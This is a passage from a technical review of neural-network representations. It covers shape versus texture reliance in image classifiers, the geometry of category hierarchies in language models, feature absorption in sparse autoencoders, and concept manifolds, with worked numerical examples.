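One weakness of the experiment is that Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues at once, so a network can lose one and still be right. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The loss from suppressing texture is much larger than in the 16-class experiment, although telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

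The gap between 76% and 28% is too wide for the small sample of twenty participants to matter much. The scoring matters more, because a network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5, while people just had to click on the right word. When Burgert and colleagues accepted each network's top answer regardless of confidence, the 28% rose to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's score rose from 65% to 75%, close to the human level.

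The interventions also differed in strength. By the study's measurements, the bilateral filter preserved about half of the fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle preserved only 15–20% of the edge structure. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may be because the filter disrupted texture less than the shuffle disrupted shape.

The hardest problem is distinguishing local shape from texture. Shuffling a 224-pixel picture on a 6 × 6 grid cuts it into pieces about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet that uses 33-pixel squares ignores their arrangement by design, but it would probably do badly on the shuffled pictures too, because most of its squares would be cut. A square fits inside a piece in only about 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones, so fewer than 2% of the squares would remain whole. Both a network that recognises eyes and snouts and one that recognises coarse textures should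 therefore lose a lot of accuracy on this test.

### Preference, dependence and encoding

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: which cue decides the label when shape and texture conflict, which cue the network needs for accuracy on ordinary images, and which cues it encodes. The answers can differ widely, as in a hypothetical network that adds up evidence for each class. In a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 3 points to "cat", the fur adds 4, and no other class gets more than 2.

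If the cat is given elephant skin, "elephant" scores 4 points and "cat" scores 3. If every class works this way, the network's shape bias is 0%. When the fur is removed from the ordinary photograph, "cat" still has the highest score, by 3 points to 2. When the fur is kept and the shape is scrambled, it leads by 4 to 2. The network always follows texture when the two cues conflict, but it encodes both and can classify the cat correctly with either one removed. The 22% reported by Geirhos and colleagues and the 80% reported by Burgert and colleagues could therefore both be correct for a ResNet-50.

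Baker and colleagues had already warned that shape information might be present in a network but overshadowed by other cues, which they called the latency problem. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies, one of them *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, for the point that intermediate layers can still encode shape when it doesn't determine the output.

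### Better conflicts

The objection about backgrounds was right. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the background texture masked out. Shape bias rose substantially across a broad range of networks, even though the objects' shapes were unchanged. In standard networks, the masking raised it about as much as training on stylised pictures does.

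The images are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of pictures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. For cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people often can't identify the texture, the human shape bias of 96% partly reflects unclear textures.

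The formula for shape bias is also a problem because it discards answers that match neither cue. A network that picks the shape's class for 8% of the images and the texture's class for 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on how many labels the network can choose from. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks choosing among all their labels matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the same networks could choose only among the benchmark's categories for the same images, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set.

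Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, from ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. Each of its 6,000 pictures isolates one cue, and human agreement is 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. A network's sensitivity to each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of labels. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three pictures would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

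That is a large change, but it comes partly from measuring something different. When each cue is shown on its own, a figure near one half means that ResNet-50 is about as good at recognising hourglasses by their shape as coral by its texture. That doesn't mean the network would call a cat with elephant skin a cat. The balance also depends on the twenty classes, which Kim and colleagues selected partly because networks can recognise them from a single cue.

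### Suppression of equal strength

Jiang and colleagues address the unequal interventions in the suppression experiment. Their idea is to compare a loss of texture with a loss of shape only when both have made the categories equally hard to separate. They describe every picture by a fixed set of handcrafted measurements, with no neural network involved, and compute

$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

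where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If $J$ is 2.0 for the clean pictures and 1.5 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25, and the fair comparison is with a distortion of shape that also has an SDI of 0.25.

At matched values, all five convolutional networks tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy when images lost texture than when they lost shape. This reverses the ranking reported by Burgert and colleagues.

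But matching may not be what reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both interventions. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which softens contours as well as fine detail, and disrupted shape by warping the picture smoothly instead of cutting it up, so a warped eye stays in one piece beside a warped snout. In a pilot test at one fixed setting, before any matching, their ResNet-50 already kept only 64% under blur and 72% under warping. They also fitted the index's reference space to the same 800 clean pictures, using up to 512 components, so some of the clean separability is probably overfitting that almost any alteration would undo. A stronger test would apply the matching to the original shuffle and filter.

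Different ways of removing texture or shape still lead to different conclusions about which cue ordinary accuracy depends on. But the results consistently show that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks lose a lot of accuracy when blurring or cutting removes detail at the scale of small parts.

### One set of patches, two animals

Unlike these tests, the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues isolate the arrangement of parts, the component of shape that a part hierarchy depends on most. Each anagram consists of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produces them by removing noise step by step. At each step it averages the changes that would make one order look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network that only counts local features can't label both correctly.

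A network scores a point only when it gets both pictures of a pair right. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right. Over the 72 pairs, BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, which suggests that patterns along the seams between patches don't reveal the answer. ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy that was trained to match pictures with captions, scored 78%. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, scored 61%. The best networks approached human performance.

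Training on stylised pictures greatly raises shape bias but barely changed the score. The same was true of adversarial training, which makes networks robust to tiny input changes designed to fool them. A network can therefore become much more shape-biased by ignoring texture, without getting better at combining parts into a whole.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time, so that each patch of the picture could draw only on patches one or two steps away. The anagram score collapsed when they did this in the middle layers. Leaving only the more distant patches available had little effect. DINOv2 thus needs long-range comparisons to solve the anagrams.

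Some of SigLIP's and DINOv2's advantage on the anagrams may come from exposure to paintings in training. The anagrams look like paintings in black on grey, and both models trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains.

### Architecture, training and subject matter

Vision transformers do somewhat better than convolutional networks in most of these comparisons, but much of the difference disappears when the training is comparable. With local shape suppressed, the plain ViT kept 64% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%. In the pilot by Jiang and colleagues, transformers kept 84% on average under both blur and warping, while convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping. The transformers included models trained in quite different ways, so their average reflects differences in training as well as architecture.

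Training with captions seems to help more consistently. CLIP, an earlier network trained in the same way as SigLIP, is the closest to humans in the table. It is within two percentage points of them for global shape, local shape and colour, and within three for texture. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all the CLIP-style and DINOv2 models they tested with REFINED-BIAS. On a smaller scale, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a marked shift from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images when language guides the training of an image classifier.

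CLIP's near-human profile does not extend to every test of shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used scenes whose elements together form a large abstract shape, which people see effortlessly. CLIP models named the shape in 15–17% of the pictures. Among large models that answer questions about images, GPT-4o named it in 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even when told explicitly to look for a shape. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures may not describe current systems.

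The best result, 36%, came from a standard ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained first on blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures. They then improved the pictures gradually, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, this raised the shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder schedule raised it to 70% and improved accuracy from 63% to 65%. The gradual increase in sensitivity to contrast mattered most. In an intermediate version with a shape bias of 85%, contrast alone raised the bias from 34% to 73%, and blur alone raised it to only 41%. This method also passes a test that stylised training fails. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures recognised only 14% of the hidden shapes, and its representations still grouped the pictures by scene.

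How much a classifier relies on texture also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets and repeated the suppression experiment. Converting the pictures to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Suppressing texture had a moderate effect for tissue and blood cells but little for retinas and skin. It caused large losses on all five satellite datasets, where shuffling the pieces reduced accuracy less than it does for everyday photographs. A field or a residential area has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline, so relying on texture is appropriate for this task.

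### Two routes or a range of distances

The experiments give little support to the idea that a classifier has separate routes for texture and shape, with a balance between them that training can shift. If there were a single balance, greater sensitivity to one cue should mean less sensitivity to the other. But Kim and colleagues found that training on blended or partly masked pictures made ResNet-50s more sensitive to both cues, and that more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both. None of these studies found separate texture and shape components inside a network. "Texture" and "shape" describe what experimenters did to the pictures, and a small feature, such as a snout 30 pixels wide, can count as either.

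The distance over which a network can combine features describes it better than a choice between texture and shape. A BagNet's design limits this distance to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. VGG-16 behaves as if its limit were around 30 pixels, although its neurons cover much larger areas of the image. Deeper convolutional networks combine features over somewhat longer distances, and DINOv2 does so across much of the image. Reliance on a hierarchy of parts is therefore also a matter of degree. Standard ImageNet classifiers use small parts heavily, but how those parts fit together into a whole animal affects their decisions less than visualizations of their upper layers suggest.

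The representations of the anagrams support this. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches have more similar representations than two wolves made from different patches, and this remains true up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, the early layers show the same pattern, but in the later layers the two wolves have the more similar representations.

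## Category trees in language models

A category tree places owls under birds and birds under animals. It differs from a hierarchy of parts, in which fur and snouts make up a dog, because a bird is a kind of animal and not a part of one. Language models are a good place to look for category trees because their vocabularies contain names for thousands of categories at every level. Several groups have found the tree in the positions of those names in a model's representation space. They disagree about how much of it would appear for any list of words in a space with so many dimensions, and about what produces the rest.

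### Why "animal" becomes a vector

Early formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis covered contrasts between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", but a category such as "animal" has no paired word to subtract. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the hypothesis to categories by working out what properties a vector for "animal" would need.

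Their derivation starts at the model's output. The last layer produces a vector $\ell$ for the text so far, and the model stores an output vector $g(y)$, called an unembedding, for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the word's score, and

$$P(y \mid \ell) \propto e^{\,\ell \cdot g(y)}$$

To steer the model, one adds a vector $v$ to $\ell$, which raises the score of each word by $v \cdot g(y)$. If $v$ represents "animal" and nothing else, adding it should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "sparrow" and "trout". Otherwise $v$ would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird". The odds between two words depend only on the difference between their scores, so $v$ has to raise the scores of all animal words equally. With a suitable choice of origin, it leaves all other words alone:

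$$v \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $b$ turns a direction into a vector. A direction has no natural length, since $2v$ also steers towards animals. Park and colleagues take $v$ to have length 1 in this formula and scale it to length $b$, so that the projection of every animal word onto the animal direction ends exactly at the tip of the animal vector. Once the vectors have lengths, they can be subtracted, and "fish" minus "bird" gives the direction that steers from birds to fish.

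The right angles follow from this. All animals project to the same point on the animal vector, so the step from birds to fish has no component along it. An invented example with three dimensions shows the pattern:

$$\text{animal} = (2,0,0), \quad \text{bird} = (2,1,0), \quad \text{fish} = (2,0,1)$$

Steering from bird to fish adds (0, −1, 1), which leaves the animal component at 2. The step from animal to bird, (0, 1, 0), is also perpendicular to the animal vector. The nine animals in the opening example split into a part for birds and a step towards owls, but the two were not perpendicular. Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that each level of the tree has its own perpendicular set of directions.

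Language models represent sibling categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as the corners of a shape. In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues proved that this shape is a simplex (a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four) if the right context can give the siblings any desired probabilities. The simplex's sides can differ in length, whereas the class means in neural collapse are all the same distance apart.

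Angles depend on the scaling of the axes, so the theory must also specify a scaling. Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, to be perpendicular. They approximate this by *whitening*, which means subtracting the average unembedding, then stretching and shrinking the space until the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. A compensating change to $\ell$ keeps the model's probabilities the same.

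### The test on 957 categories

Park and colleagues took their test categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree of increasingly specific meanings. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. For each category, they used 70% of the words to find a direction along which the members have large and nearly equal projections. Then they projected the other 30% onto that direction.

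The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores dropped to about 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

The vectors of related categories also pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the invented bird and fish vectors it is 4/5, because they share the animal component. The measured similarities followed distances in WordNet, and siblings had high similarity. As predicted, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0.

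Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of steering with a normalised plant-to-animal vector. Adding it raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. The effect on reptile and mammal words varied across pairs, however, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three.

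This calculation is weaker evidence than an intervention on a running network. The change in log-odds between two words is $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$ in every context, so it depends only on the unembeddings. The calculation confirms that the vectors would steer the output as intended, but it can't show whether the layers before the output use the tree to make predictions.

### The same shapes from nonsense

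Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere in such a space. They repeated the plots with invented categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and separately with an unembedding matrix of random numbers. Both tests produced much the same plots as the animals in a trained model. They also plotted words for joy against a vector for sadness. The words clustered around zero, although one might expect opposites to have negative values.

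Their explanation begins with whitening, which tends to push word vectors towards right angles with one another. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make them all exactly perpendicular. Suppose this has happened to six words, *a* to *f*, each with a vector of length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a special kind of blegg, a "lant". Taking each category's vector as the average of its members gives

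$$\text{blegg} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c), \quad \text{lant} = a, \quad \text{blegg} \cdot (\text{lant} - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent, exactly as Park and colleagues predict for birds and animals, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues write the vectors as sums, for which this relation fails. Averages match the scaling that Park and colleagues use.)

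Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 words but only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random directions in $n$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular when $n$ is large. Their cosines typically have a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.022 for Gemma-2B. The relations for made-up categories should therefore still hold approximately.

Three points form a simplex (a triangle) unless they lie on one line, and four form a simplex (a tetrahedron) unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, such alignments almost never occur by chance. Another category's vector is also very unlikely to fall inside the simplex, because the simplex fills only a thin slice of the space.

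### What the shuffled controls rule out

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that added more. One new control replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between this random parent's vector and the vector from it to the child was far from 0.

High dimension alone doesn't explain why the cosine for true parents is near 0. The step from category $q$ to category $c$ is $c - q$, which contains $q$ with a minus sign. If unrelated categories have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between this step and $q$ is −0.71.

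The cosine can also be 0 because the parent's words include the child's, as in the blegg example. Park and colleagues found that the cosine stayed near 0 when they shuffled the unembeddings but kept the word lists nested. They then drew 70% of the words for each category independently, so that some birds in the bird sample were missing from the animal sample. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real unembeddings but moved away from 0 with the shuffled ones.

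That shift is easy to estimate when the word vectors are perpendicular. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, 70% of the child's sample also appears in the parent's, and the cosine is about −0.24. In magnitude, this is roughly ten times what two random directions would give.

The real cosine stays near 0 because "sparrow" has about the same projection as other animals on an animal vector fitted without it. When category vectors are averages, the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent's vector exactly when the child's words have the same average projection on that vector as the parent's words. The right angle is therefore mostly a restatement of the held-out result that category membership generalises to words outside the sample.

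Park also disputed the emotion plot because it included no estimate of a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random directions, as expected for two emotions that share a parent. The cosine between sadness and the difference between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.68, so the two emotions don't satisfy the relation for a parent and child. The 0.68 is weak evidence for anything more, since two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

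The controls leave the individual claims in different positions:

| Claim about the geometry | Null comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words lie near their category's vector | Shuffled unembeddings | Exceeds chance |
| Sibling categories have similar vectors | Shuffled unembeddings | Exceeds chance |
| The step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent | Shuffled unembeddings, independent samples | Exceeds chance |
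| The difference between siblings is perpendicular to the parent | Random vectors | Expected by default |
| Siblings form a simplex | Nonsense categories, random matrix | Expected by default |

High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the tree, but the best evidence for the tree is the similarity between related words, and the polytopes add very little to that evidence.

### A tree from word counts

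*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proposes that language models learn category trees from the statistics of text. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other, and a model that learns from those statistics will reproduce the tree. This explanation is simpler than the possibility that models place related words together because a tree helps them reason about categories.

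They measure co-occurrence relative to chance. If $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of two words and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding them close together, then

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

This measure of co-occurrence is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ between two words in the tree. For a small tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart use the fitted curve $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. In this tree, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

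| Distance | Example | $f(d)$ | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | – |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text, produces vectors whose dot products approximately equal these values. The principal components of the seven words are then the eigenvectors of the 7 × 7 table of values. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scale factor, or eigenvalue, gives the amount of variation along that component.

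Take the list with +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 elsewhere. Every other word is equally far from both, so the two contributions cancel there. At "bird" the result is

$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80$$

and at "fish" it is −1.80. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and so is the corresponding list for "flower" and "tree".

For the split between animals and plants, put $x$ at "animal", 1 at "bird" and "fish", and the negatives of these numbers on the plant side. Multiplying by the table gives

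$$\begin{aligned}
\text{at bird:} \quad & x\,[f(1) - f(3)] + f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4) = 0.524x + 2.105 \\
\text{at animal:} \quad & x\,[f(0) - f(2)] + 2\,[f(1) - f(3)] = 1.801x + 1.047
\end{aligned}$$

The list is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2.71, when the value at "animal" is about 1.15 times the value at "bird". The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because "bird", "fish" and "animal" are on the same side of it, so their contributions add.

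The component with the largest eigenvalue, 3.47, gives all seven words the same sign, so it does not separate the branches. The next three components are the animal–plant split, with an eigenvalue of 2.71, and the two lower splits, with 1.80 each. The fifth varies only with depth, and its eigenvalue of 1.73 is close enough to 1.80 that a little noise in real data could mix it with the lower splits.

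Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from broad splits to fine ones, holds for any complete binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They tested it on 15-word subtrees of WordNet, sampling up to 5,000 subtrees for each root. To allow for mixing among components, they compared the space spanned by the first $k$ components with the predicted space. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about $k/15$ by chance. Both word2vec and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B scored well above versions with shuffled labels. Results for Gemma were similar with and without whitening, so the tree cannot be a product of whitening.

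They also constructed artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated the test with parents and children. The steps to the children were again nearly perpendicular to their parents, as in Gemma, while false parents gave values well away from 0. Pairwise word counts are therefore enough to produce the pattern that Park and colleagues derived from the requirements of steering. (Related arguments from word statistics predict the circles that months form.)

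Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive this geometry. Their results show that word counts are enough to produce it, but other factors could also keep related categories together in a transformer. The theory doesn't cover how transformers learn, and the tests leave out ambiguous words, whose position in the tree depends on context.

### Broad distinctions first

The order of the eigenvalues also suggests an order of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks that learn to predict the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly. Their networks have no nonlinear steps, which makes the learning process solvable. In a network with two layers of weights and small starting values, each split in the tree grows independently according to

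$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the split in the training data and $a$ its strength in the network so far. Growth is slow while $a$ is tiny, then fast, then slow again as $a$ approaches $s$. A split that starts at $a_0$ reaches half its final strength at time $\ln(s/a_0 - 1)/(2s)$.

For the organism tree with $a_0 = 0.001$, the network has half learned the animal–plant split (eigenvalue $s = 2.71$) at time 1.46 and the bird–fish split ($s = 1.80$) at time 2.08. For a while, it distinguishes animals from plants but treats birds and fish alike. Saxe and colleagues offered this as an explanation for why children also learn broad categories before narrow ones. The same order is only a prediction for large language models, which are nonlinear and learn from text rather than lists of properties.

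### Sparse autoencoders and nested categories

Park and colleagues point out that nested categories are hard for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate, because the vectors for categories such as "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are nearly parallel. They suggest an SAE dictionary with one direction for "animal" and others for the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird".

The sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE discourages that solution. With directions of length 1, the invented bird vector (2, 1, 0) needs a strength of 2 for "animal" and 1 for the step to "bird", a total of 3. One merged direction pointing at (2, 1, 0) needs a strength of only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but a penalty on either the total strength or the number of active directions favours the merged direction.

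The animal direction then stays inactive for birds, although birds are animals. This failure is called *feature absorption*, because the narrow feature has absorbed the broad one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented it in *A is for Absorption*, where a direction that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to "short", which had its own direction. Anyone using such a direction as a detector would miss these cases without warning.

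*Feature splitting* is a related effect of dictionary size. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that a feature with one direction in a small dictionary can split into several narrower features in a larger one. A dictionary large enough to have separate directions for "bird", "fish" and "mammal" may have none for animals in general. The number of features an SAE finds therefore depends partly on the dictionary size its designers choose.

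Hierarchical dictionaries are trained in a way that preserves broad features. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, consist of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the input using only its own directions. Suppose the innermost dictionary has just one direction and must reconstruct a bird, a fish and an unspecified animal at (2, 0, 0). The animal direction leaves a total squared error of 2, compared with 2.6 for the merged bird direction, so the broad feature is the better choice. The outer dictionaries can then add the finer steps. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity but substantially better at keeping features apart.

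*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The new encoder chooses one direction, subtracts that direction's contribution, and chooses the next from what is left, so later directions can refine earlier ones. In a vision-language model, which places images and captions in one space, this method found structure common to both that ordinary SAEs had largely missed.

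Matryoshka training rewards broad features followed by narrow ones, so it will tend to produce that order on other data too. A tree found with these better dictionaries is therefore not independent evidence that the network has one. To test whether the nesting comes from the network, one would have to train the same dictionary on shuffled or random representations.

### Inside the network

The results of Park and colleagues and of Nava and Wyart concern output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. They do not cover names such as "Babe Ruth", which take several tokens, or the layers in which a model determines what a name refers to. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

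Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, works on prompts such as "Osaka is part of". It takes the representation of the last token of "Osaka" at an intermediate layer and approximates the rest of the model's computation, up to the representation of "Japan", by a linear map

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

Sakata and colleagues use a separate map for each level of the tree in each of five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Approximately inverting a map turns a parent's representation into a direction among the children's representations, such as one for "part of Japan". To classify a child, they choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's representation.

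The location maps were trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, using only facts that the models already answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the correct parent for 68% of locations, 72% of organisms, 89% of people and 93% of organisations, but only 52% of research topics. Averaging the representations of each parent's children to form a prototype reached 29–47%.

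The steering calculation was made at the output, but this study also intervened on running models. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, the intervention would subtract the direction for France at every layer and add the one for Germany. It would succeed if Germany became the more probable answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, interventions succeeded in 57–67% of cases, except for research topics, where they succeeded in 35%. They changed the model's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball to soccer, but failed to change its answer for LeBron James to tennis. In Qwen3 14B, the parents were about as easy to read off as in the other models, yet interventions succeeded in only 12% of cases for organisms and research topics. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may encode the prediction itself nonlinearly.

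Maps can also recover the tree well from directions that the model doesn't rely on. Maps trained on one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but intervening with them usually had much less effect and sometimes almost never worked. Within a domain, accuracy and intervention success peaked when the maps used about 150–250 of the 3,000–5,000 available dimensions.

Sakata and colleagues also argue that the trees have a similar shape in all five domains. They compared the clusters and loops in each set of points and found an average distance of 1.88 between domains and 4.87 between a domain and ordinary text. But only the domain points had passed through the learned maps and an averaging step, so some of the resemblance between domains may come from this processing. Maps trained on shuffled pairs of children and parents would be a fairer baseline.

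The interventions show that the models use directions for category membership, but not that they use the nesting of categories. Each intervention counts as a success if it makes the new parent more probable than the old one, which tests only a single level of the tree. Categories read from the representations can also be inconsistent across levels. For "dolphin", the method correctly identified the order Cetacea at one level but gave fish instead of mammal at the next. A direct test of the tree would move Osaka from Japan to France and check whether the model then also places it in Europe.

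## Concepts on curved manifolds

Category trees organise separate things, such as birds and fish, but other concepts are ordered or vary by degree, such as weekdays, temperatures or the number of characters in a line of text. According to the manifold view, a network represents the values of such a concept along a curve or surface, and later layers use its shape in their computations. The best evidence comes from language models, where researchers have found days and months arranged in loops and have traced how one model builds a curve and uses it for counting.

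### Data, classes and concepts

The word "manifold" has three common uses in this field. The *data manifold* is the set of realistic inputs, and it does not depend on any network. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like noise, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

Class manifolds and concept manifolds, by contrast, are structures in a network's representations. The theory of class manifolds is about whether a later layer can separate the cloud of points for one class from the cloud for another, such as dogs from cats. A concept manifold, such as the loop formed by the days of the week, is interesting for what a position along the curve means.

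### How many classes a layer can separate

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2018) calculates how many class manifolds a linear classifier can separate in a layer of $N$ neurons. Suppose each of $P$ classes is randomly labelled +1 or −1. The classifier needs a flat boundary with every point of the +1 classes on one side and every point of the −1 classes on the other. For large $N$, such a boundary almost always exists below a critical value of $P$ and almost never above it. The *capacity* $\alpha$ is this critical value divided by $N$.

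If each class is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a layer of 4,096 neurons can handle 8,192 classes. At the other extreme, each class extends without limit in $D$ directions. The boundary then has to run parallel to all of these directions, or it would cut through the class. $P$ classes take up $PD$ dimensions in this way, and in the remaining $N - PD$ dimensions each class is a point again. Therefore

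$$P = 2(N - PD), \qquad \alpha = \frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}$$

With $D = 25$, the same layer can handle only about 160 classes.

Real class manifolds fall between these extremes. Their capacity depends on their dimension $D$ and on their radius $R$ relative to the distance of their centre from the origin. When $R$ is small and $D$ is large, a class behaves roughly like a point that must stay at least $R\sqrt{D}$ from the boundary, in units of the typical distance between a class centre and a random boundary. For $R = 0.2$ and $D = 25$, this margin is 1 and the capacity is about 0.5, or some 2,100 classes. Doubling the radius reduces the capacity to about 0.2.

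Chung and colleagues calculate $R$ and $D$ from *anchor points*, the points of a class that limit where a boundary can go. Variation that doesn't limit the boundary doesn't count toward either measure. Their radius therefore differs from the one in the opening owl example, which averages over all points.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to networks trained to recognise objects. Capacity rose through the layers as the radius and dimension of the classes fell and their centres became less correlated. The correlations matter because the simple formula assumes that the centres have random locations and orientations, as *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes. A category tree violates that assumption because it places related classes, such as owls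 and sparrows, near each other.

### Sums of points on curves

A representation usually encodes several concepts at once. In the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train", the representation of the last token may reflect the day, the tense and the language. Bhalla and colleagues model this with an additive mixture of manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps this value to a point on the concept's manifold.

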